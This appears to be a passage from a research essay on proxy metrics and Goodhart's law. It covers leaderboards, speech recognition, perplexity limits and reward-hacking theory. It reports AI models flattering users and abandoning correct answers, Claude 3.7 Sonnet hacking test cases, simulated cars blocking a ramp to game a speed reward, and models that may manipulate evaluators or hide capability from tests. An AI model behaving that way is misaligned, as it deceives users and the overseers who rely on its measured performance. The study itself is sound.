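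LMArena agreed to state explicitly that everyone may test several versions and to label retired models. If a developer has tested more than ten versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck, but developers can still select versions that suit voters' tastes.

### Sycophancy in 2026

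Models released since the GPT-4o episode still tend to side with their users. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The messages covered 30 decisions, each presented by a user leaning one way and again by a user leaning the other. Every model gave more arguments, on average, for the user's side than against it, and the study found no significant trend in this bias since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) also found no steady improvement across three generations of Google's Gemini, whose average sycophancy scores were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48.

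Other tests measure how often a model changes its answer when a user objects, but a single rate can be misleading. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave eleven recent models 240 moral questions and then applied different kinds of pressure. In one version, the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in another, the user mildly questioned the answer without offering an alternative.

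| | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

*Extra changes of answer compared with simply asking again, in percentage points.*

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, though Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under either. Huang and Zhang do not assume the consensus answers to these questions are true, so they do not count a changed answer as a mistake. In arithmetic, where answers are right or wrong, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Simply counting changed answers would classify both as sycophantic.

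Training after the initial stage of learning from text seems to make models more likely to drop an answer when a user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different points in their training. Models that had only learned from text rarely did this, but every version with further training did. The further training includes imitating example replies as well as preference training, so the comparison does not establish human approval as the cause.

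Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions with or without a chatbot. The chatbot brought opposing groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became more accurate. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not push them apart.

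People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, though the differences were tiny (0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales). Companies may therefore gain little by making chatbots more flattering than they already are. People rated whole conversations in this experiment, while a ChatGPT user can reward one pleasing reply with a click. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that current research does not test how people perceive it.

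### Better judgements

Better-informed raters can help reduce errors that a more accurate reward model cannot correct. Hosking and colleagues suggest giving knowledgeable annotators precise instructions and worked examples. Wen's experiment, which used true correctness as the reward, shows how much a reliable judge could help in principle. Expert annotators cost much more, though, and can still miss errors in long or unfamiliar work.

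Developers can also write down what raters should value. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published principles for its models, already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out, so a written rule achieves little unless someone tests for it. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. For common misconceptions, best-of-n sampling with this change selected truthful replies somewhat more often than with the original reward model, but much less often than with a perfect judge of truth. Many developers now use an AI model as the judge, which makes written principles easier to apply. Wang and colleagues warn that this moves the gap between the proxy and human values, because the trained model then learns to satisfy the judge's approximation of those values, including its blind spots.

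A third option is to ask users for their ratings later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, though it gave no results. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's enthusiastic advice may judge that advice more accurately six months later than right after reading it. Delay helps less with errors the user never discovers, since a person who gets a convincing but false account of a historical event may be just as satisfied a year later.

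## Weak metrics that still produced real progress

Speech recognition made enormous progress with a crude standard score. Its target is still simpler than that of translation or conversation, because anyone with the recording can check a transcript, while raters often can't tell whether a chatbot's account of an event is true.

### Word error rate

To calculate the *word error rate*, a program compares a system's transcript with a human one. It finds the smallest number of changes that separate them, counting substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the human transcript (N):

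word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

Suppose a doctor says, "Do not give him the blue tablets."

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not give him a blue tablet | 2 substitutions | 2/7 = 29% |
| Do give him the blue tablets | 1 deletion | 1/7 = 14% |

All words count alike, so the transcript that could harm the patient gets the better score.

ROUGE has a similar flaw, but the flaw does less damage in speech recognition. A recording usually has one correct transcript, while an article has many good summaries, so a speech recognition system has few ways to lower its error rate other than recognizing more words. Its mistakes also don't depend on how much they matter to the listener. Dangerous errors therefore tend to become rarer along with harmless ones.

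### Shared recordings and a neutral referee

In *Why HLT Works* (2015), a talk on human language technology, the linguist Mark Liberman traces the field's methods to an earlier loss of credibility. In 1966, a committee led by John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Three years later, Pierce published a letter on speech recognition that compared many of its researchers to mad inventors. Funding shrank, and although the US Defense Department's research agency paid for a five-year speech programme in the 1970s, it did not renew it.

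In the mid-1980s the agency, by then called DARPA, tried again under a programme manager named Charles Wayne. This time, all the teams worked on the same recordings, and the standards institute NIST scored each team with a fixed metric on recordings it had not heard. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But the teams could also run the scoring program themselves, and Liberman recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

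The statistician David Donoho made this arrangement famous in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), using Liberman's name for it, the *common task framework*. It consists of public training data, competitors predicting the same thing, and a referee who automatically scores their entries on hidden test data. Donoho considers it a crucial and underrated reason for machine learning's success.

The score let funders see whether their money had bought any improvement, and it helped researchers notice small improvements, which added up over the years. The programme also kept making the task harder. Early tests used spoken questions about ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and later ones used newspaper articles read aloud, news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

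### From laboratory scores to voice assistants

Progress in transcribing telephone conversations was slow for much of the 2000s. Around 2011, Microsoft researchers cut the error rate by about a third with deep neural networks, and in 2016 another Microsoft team reached 5.9% on a standard set of conversations, about the same as professional transcribers. Google said its own speech recognition error rate fell from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017.

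A rough calculation shows what those figures meant for users. If each word has the same independent chance of error, a ten-word request is transcribed without a mistake 7% of the time at an error rate of 23%, 43% of the time at 8%, and 61% at 4.9%. Real errors cluster, so the true figures should be higher. A voice assistant has to understand most requests to be more than a novelty.

Apple's Siri appeared in 2011 and Amazon's Echo speaker in 2014. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites Donoho's view that voice recognition on phones and Google Translate grew out of decades of work on common tasks. Faster computers and many more recordings also helped, so it is hard to say how much the shared score contributed.

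A low average error rate can also hide that a system works better for some people than others. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. In a test set with few Black speakers, this difference would barely change the overall average.

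### 120 competitions on reused test sets

Testing every hour makes it easy to overfit to the test data. *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt's paper on competition leaderboards, mentions that users of Kaggle, a machine learning contest website, often complained on its forums about inflated scores.

Kaggle guards against this by splitting each test set in two. During a contest, participants see only their scores on the public part, but scores on the private part decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) used both scores from 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, to measure how much participants had adapted to the public part.

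The contests showed little overfitting. In the one with the most submissions, more than 35,000, accuracy on the public and private test sets was almost identical. In some contests the gap was larger among the top tenth of submissions, but typically by no more than about one percentage point. The gaps were often bigger than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred. Five of the 34 contests scored on accuracy had a substantially larger average gap. Four of these had very small test sets or data from only a few people, and the fifth used a non-random data split.

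The size of the test set explains much of this. Suppose 1,000 systems all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors. The luckiest system would score above its true accuracy by about 14 points on 90 test examples, 1.3 points on 10,000, and 0.3 points on 250,000, according to the earlier best-of-n formula. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

They also cite several theoretical explanations. Mania and colleagues note that real submissions resemble one another and make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand of them offer far fewer than a thousand chances to get lucky. Feldman and colleagues show that tests with many classes are harder to overfit, since learning that a guess was wrong still leaves many possible labels. Zrnic and Hardt argue that ordinary analysts exploit past scores much less effectively than they could in the worst case. As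 a remedy, Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that updates a participant's score only when a new submission clearly beats the previous best.

Deliberately tuning for the public score can still do some harm. In a 2014 contest to detect the Higgs boson in particle physics data, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth in the final ranking, which was still an excellent result in a contest with nearly 2,000 participants. Small datasets are a more common problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reviews studies in which tuned systems often did worse on new data, especially with about 1,000 examples or fewer. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which looks back on 15 years of contests, finds that public and private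 scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

This is good news about test sets, but it doesn't show that the metric was the right one, because the public and private scores use the same formula, usually on data from the same source. A pneumonia detector that relies on recognizing the hospital would do equally well on both.

### Predicting the next word

Training language models on a narrow score has produced even broader results. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *cross-entropy loss* is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss.

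Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2 to the next four words of a text. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08 + 0.69)/4 = 1.21, and the perplexity is e^1.21, or about 3.4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words.

Predicting the next word of an existing text has little use in itself, but it can require useful skills. Given "The pharmacist had 14 tablets, gave away 5 and had ... left", a model that has learned only which words often occur together might predict "some" or "none", while one that can subtract will predict "nine". The internet also contains translations, proofs, computer programs and arguments between people who want different things. A model predicts such text better if it can translate, reason, program or follow what each person wants, so training it to lower its prediction loss rewards all of these skills.

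In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text, and that other methods mostly make use of it. Some direct evidence supports this. GPT-3, trained only to predict text, scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing would score 25%. OpenAI also reported in 2023 that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% afterwards.

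However, the loss is a poor guide to which skills a model has. Suppose that one word in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns arithmetic, so its average probability for these answers rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each answer falls by about 4.5, but the average loss over all words falls by only 0.0045. Slightly better predictions of punctuation could lower the average by the same amount.

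### Equal loss, unequal ability

Training on text, or *pretraining*, is now only the first stage. Reinforcement learning then teaches a model to solve problems and carry out tasks, and the pretraining loss cannot register any improvement from this stage. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, lists figures that Anthropic published for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
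| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests.*

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but scores lower than o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Loss therefore captured almost none of the large improvement in OpenAI's models over that period.

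In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) fitted a line to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index from their perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Perplexity was still informative, since perplexity and release date together explained 90% of the variation in scores.

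### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026, as part of a dispute about AI safety, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses and proposed that AI companies use perplexity, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their models. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's main test data was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

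A company can measure perplexity before the later stages of training, and unlike most benchmarks, it has no ceiling that models will soon reach. But nobody knew in advance that mathematical discoveries would begin near 0.76, and the forecast for 0.70 extrapolates from a few past models.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's losses too and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes in detail. Loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit could block GPT-4.5 but allow the more capable o3. Companies could also change their training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement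 learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The second drawback is that a limit gives developers a reason to make the loss look high, which is easy to do. Without a limit, a developer who wants a low loss on unseen text has to build a model that predicts it well, which is why the score stayed useful through years of training models directly on it. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z because it gives every word containing that letter a probability of zero. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be brilliant in every other respect. An auditor would notice a missing letter, but might not notice a subtler change.

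Companies are hard to compare even when none of them cheats. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that the two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies would shift their effort to whatever the cap doesn't cover. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds, from Kaplan's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

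Kaplan would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These measures address the largest gap in loss as a metric and are compatible with Pachocki's proposal, which never relied on loss alone. But companies could understate these measures too, for example by testing a model without the tools or instructions it needs to perform at its best.

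### When a weak metric is good enough

Speech recognition and language modelling suggest that weak metrics can be worth tolerating. A developer choosing between two systems only needs to know which is better. A crude score can therefore guide a field for years if it ranks systems correctly and takes little compute, and if people check it regularly and replace it with something better once it stops being useful.

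Correct ranking is the hardest of these conditions to guarantee. The ranking of models by ImageNet accuracy held on a second test set of similar photographs, and BLEU often ranked translation systems of the same type correctly. But BLEU underrated Systran, and pretraining loss ranks GPT-4.5 ahead of o3. Both rankings failed on systems built in different ways, which is the comparison a field most needs when judging a new approach. Even a metric that ranks finished systems correctly can be a poor training target. METEOR matched human judgments better than BLEU did, but tuning systems on it produced worse translations.

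Low cost can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 1,000 candidates by the weak metric was as good as letting a perfect judge choose among twelve. If the judge costs more than about 80 times as much per candidate, the weak metric achieves the same result for less money. However, a score that costs almost nothing is also easy to use as a training reward, which is where it gets optimized hardest. Salesforce could train on ROUGE only because a program computes it instantly.

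Human checks worked at Google in 2016, when raters saw no benefit from training a translation system on BLEU and the team left that step out. Many translation papers of the 2010s had no such check, but the field still advanced. Perhaps the researchers were lucky, or perhaps companies noticed bad ideas when they tried to use them. Occasional human checks also fail when people share the metric's blind spot, as did the users who liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

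Researchers replace a metric fairly reliably once scores reach its ceiling. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies stopped reporting the results. BLEU scores never hit such a ceiling. They could keep rising after they had stopped tracking quality, so nothing forced researchers to give the metric up. The speech programme avoided this problem by changing the recordings while keeping the metric, which worked because word error rate measured the same thing on a telephone call as on a question about ships.

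### The metrics nobody remembers

All of these examples are famous, which is a reason to distrust them as evidence that weak metrics work. Suppose that 100 fields adopt a weak metric and 20 of them make real progress. If people remember 18 of the successes but only 8 of the 80 failures, weak metrics will seem to work 69% of the time instead of 20%. Donoho observes that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used common tasks systematically. That could be true even if many other fields used common tasks and made no progress.

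This objection applies less to the study by Roelofs and colleagues, because they selected contests by fixed rules and included many forgotten ones. But they tested only whether scores held up on new data, not whether anyone found the winning systems useful. I know of no similar survey of whole fields, so the success rate is unknown.

Ideas that a metric discouraged are even harder to count. In 1996, the speech researchers Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that the demand for a lower error rate in every paper kept researchers refining the standard method, because a new approach usually does worse at first. Bourlard and Morgan had been working on neural networks, which took over the field about fifteen years later. Computers in 1996 were far too slow for the networks that eventually succeeded, so researchers might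 not have developed them much sooner even without that demand.

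## What the cases share and where they differ

The table gives one clear gap that someone measured for each metric.

| Intended quality | Proxy metric | Strongest pressure | Measured gap | What exposed it | What replaced the metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good translations | BLEU | Reinforcement learning | BLEU up 0.81 points, human score flat (4.46 to 4.44 out of 6) | Bilingual raters | Learned metrics |
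| Good translations | Learned metrics | Reinforcement learning | First in the automatic ranking, 3.2 out of 100 from people (Egyptian Arabic) | Annotators | Human evaluation of nearly every WMT entry |
| Good summaries | ROUGE | Reinforcement learning | ROUGE-1 up 2.9 points, readability down from 6.8 to 4.2 out of 10 | Crowd workers | Reward models and language-model judges |
| Recognizing objects anywhere | ImageNet accuracy | Retraining CLIP on ImageNet | Up 13 points on ImageNet, down 12 to 14 on two other tests | New test sets | Nothing, but researchers added harder tests |
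| Code that maintainers would accept | SWE-bench tests | Training on similar tests | Scores 24 points lower when maintainers judge | Project maintainers | Harder benchmarks |
| Posts worth someone's time | Engagement | Choosing from about 1,500 posts at each refresh | Users want the chosen political tweets less than chronological ones (by 0.18 standard deviations) | A survey of users | Nothing, but platforms added surveys |
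| Summaries people prefer | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | Predicted preference rose while raters' approval fell | Paid raters | Reward models trained on fresh comparisons |
| Correct, useful answers | Human approval | Reinforcement learning | People accepted 48% of wrong programs, up from 30% | Known correct answers | Nothing, but OpenAI added tests for sycophancy |
| Accurate transcripts | Word error rate | Decades of competition | 19% errors for white speakers, 35% for Black speakers | Stanford researchers | Nothing |
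| Broad ability | Loss on text | Direct training | GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score (137 against 149) | Capability tests | Capability tests, used alongside loss |

The gaps are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the metrics. Most of these metrics also did better in ordinary use than in these cases.

### Leaving out something people value

Nearly every metric in the table omits part of what people wanted. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when such an omission does harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a machine optimizes an objective that includes only some of those attributes.

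One of their examples is a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. They start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total of 16. A machine that optimizes only the first two can raise them with spare resources at first, and then by lowering the other two. The total peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. But the sum of the first two is highest at 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the total is 14.1, lower than at the start.

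Their theorem describes a worse outcome than this example does. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total below any given level. This assumes that, past some point, further gains in one attribute always cause losses elsewhere that outweigh them. One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that the model rules out improvements that make nothing else worse, which do happen in practice. For example, Google's switch to neural translation raised both BLEU and the human score.

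Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can avoid the harm by updating the objective. If people keep replacing it with one that covers the attributes that matter most at the time, they can guarantee improvement until the attributes matter about equally. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

### Proxies that are safe for any behaviour

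*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) showed that very few proxies are safe no matter how hard a system optimizes them. The paper calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward.

In a hypothetical example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns one point of true reward for each room it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, but not if it can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and earns a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and also the attic nine times out of ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy but earns an average true reward of 1.9.

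Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system can use any policy, including random ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rate all policies equally and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. This still holds when only policies with nearly the highest score are considered. If the system chooses from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy of neither kind.

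The paper acknowledges that its definition of hackability is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never find those policies. Word error rate is hackable in this sense, yet it has been useful in speech recognition for decades.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The earlier example of choosing the best of 1,000 candidates assumed that errors follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that they follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks similar in the middle but makes very large errors much more common. The errors still have three times the variance of the quality, so the correlation between score and quality is still 0.5.

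| Candidates | Expected quality, bell-curve errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 0.03 |

*Quality of the top-scoring candidate, in standard deviations above average.*

With 1,000 candidates, the winning score is typically about 12, and nearly all of it is error, because errors large enough to produce such a score are far more common than quality that high. The winner's quality peaks at around 20 candidates, so selecting from 1,000 is overoptimization, even though error and quality are independent.

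The correlation is the same in both columns, so no one could have spotted the problem from it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for thick-tailed errors. At a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, a developer should keep at least the top 49% of candidates. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not reliably solve this problem. A model can leave almost all of its replies unchanged and very occasionally produce one with an enormous score. With the errors in the table, producing a reply that scores over a million once in 100,000 times would raise the average reward by at least 10, at a cost of about 0.0003 nats. The model would be no more useful than before. ("Catastrophic" here means only that the training achieved nothing.)

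But if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty keeps improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them roughly bell-shaped. They also searched for text with extreme scores and found none large enough to exploit in this way. So heavy tails probably don't explain the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

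Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that experiment depended on quality. Such dependence can do harm even without heavy tails. For example, if a metric is exactly right about very good and very bad outputs but very noisy about mediocre ones, strict selection will mostly pick mediocre outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores.

### A correlation that holds only at the start

Designers usually choose a metric because it tracks what they want in the behaviour they have seen so far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under some starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy.

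In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But cars trained to increase it learned to block the on-ramp, which kept highway traffic moving while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38. The pneumonia detector failed in a similar way, because identifying the hospital no longer helped it at a third site.

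Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If r is the correlation under the starting policy, then, with both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))/r

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the situations the system encounters and its actions in them have moved from those under the starting policy. With r = 0.5 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.27. With D = 2, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true gain.

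Penalizing D during training raised the true reward in the traffic simulation to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward itself. But the penalty also keeps a system from taking any action much more often than its starting policy did, so it works best when that policy is already capable. The formula also needs an estimate of r, which developers seldom have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of training against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

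### Pressure, judges and profit

The most obvious explanation for the differences between the cases is how strongly each metric was optimized. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the theory as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure. This fits BLEU and the reward models for summaries, which worked better as targets under light pressure than under strong pressure.

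Optimization pressure explains much less about why some metrics lasted longer than others. Developers have trained directly on prediction loss for years, and it is still a useful score for models trained in similar ways. BLEU underrated Systran, a translation system that nobody had tuned to it. The ease of finding bad outputs that score well seems to matter more, and systems could find them much more easily with ROUGE than with word error rate.

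(A metric can also do damage without rewarding bad outputs most. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall near a common but bad output if its reward is merely above average.)

Access to cheap, independent human judgment seems to explain how long the gap between a proxy and its goal lasted better than it explains how large the gap became. Google dropped BLEU as a training reward after getting ratings of only 500 sentences, while platforms seldom ask users whether a post was worth reading. But someone also has to collect such judgments and act on them. Researchers could have hired bilingual readers throughout the 2010s, yet many translation papers relied on BLEU alone, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

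A third possibility is that gaps last when the metric's owner profits from them. This helps explain why a company might keep a metric after learning about its flaws. Facebook, for example, weakened its "good for the world" ranking because it led people to open the app less often. But engagement is the only clear example in the table, and a gap can last without such a motive. Translation researchers used BLEU for more than twenty years with no advertising revenue at stake.

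### Two readings for AI alignment

These cases can be read as hopeful for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. On that reading, general methods of the kind Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson* can advance with rough objectives, as long as people correct the objectives along the way.

Jan Leike, who worked on the 2017 experiments with human preferences, is close to this view. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the problem increasingly looks solvable, despite worrying behaviour in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of hacking test cases. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his caveat that "just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved". It also cites Greenblatt's estimate that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety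 could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

Some evidence supports this optimism. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Anthropic points out that many alignment failures, including deception, already have public benchmarks, so researchers can measure whether a remedy works.

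The more worried reading is that these corrections needed people who could recognize a bad output, and people may not be able to recognize one from a system more capable than they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but still considers the problem unsolved. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises a concern about conceptual research, which humans evaluate mainly by thinking about it, a comparatively weak check. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable, and that models may learn to manipulate their evaluators or rewrite the tests.

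Supporters of the hopeful reading can reply that people often judge work they could not have done themselves. In WMT25, annotators could still find fault with systems whose translations they rated above a professional's. People can also get help from automated researchers, which *Can we safely automate alignment research* itself expects to do a huge amount of work on testing and improving oversight methods. And some corrections in the table came from new data, without anyone spotting a bad output.

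The worried side can answer that new data helped only because someone already knew the right labels. Researchers can test an oversight method on questions with known answers, but they must then trust it on questions without known answers, where a correlation measured on familiar cases may not hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also depends on people noticing what is happening and changing the objective in time. In an extreme example, a commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* says that a smart expert's opinion of an alignment proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains "superhumanly clever manipulation".

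None of the cases in the table tests this directly. The closest is the experiment in which people accepted more wrong programs after training, but they had only ten minutes per program and might have found the errors with more time.
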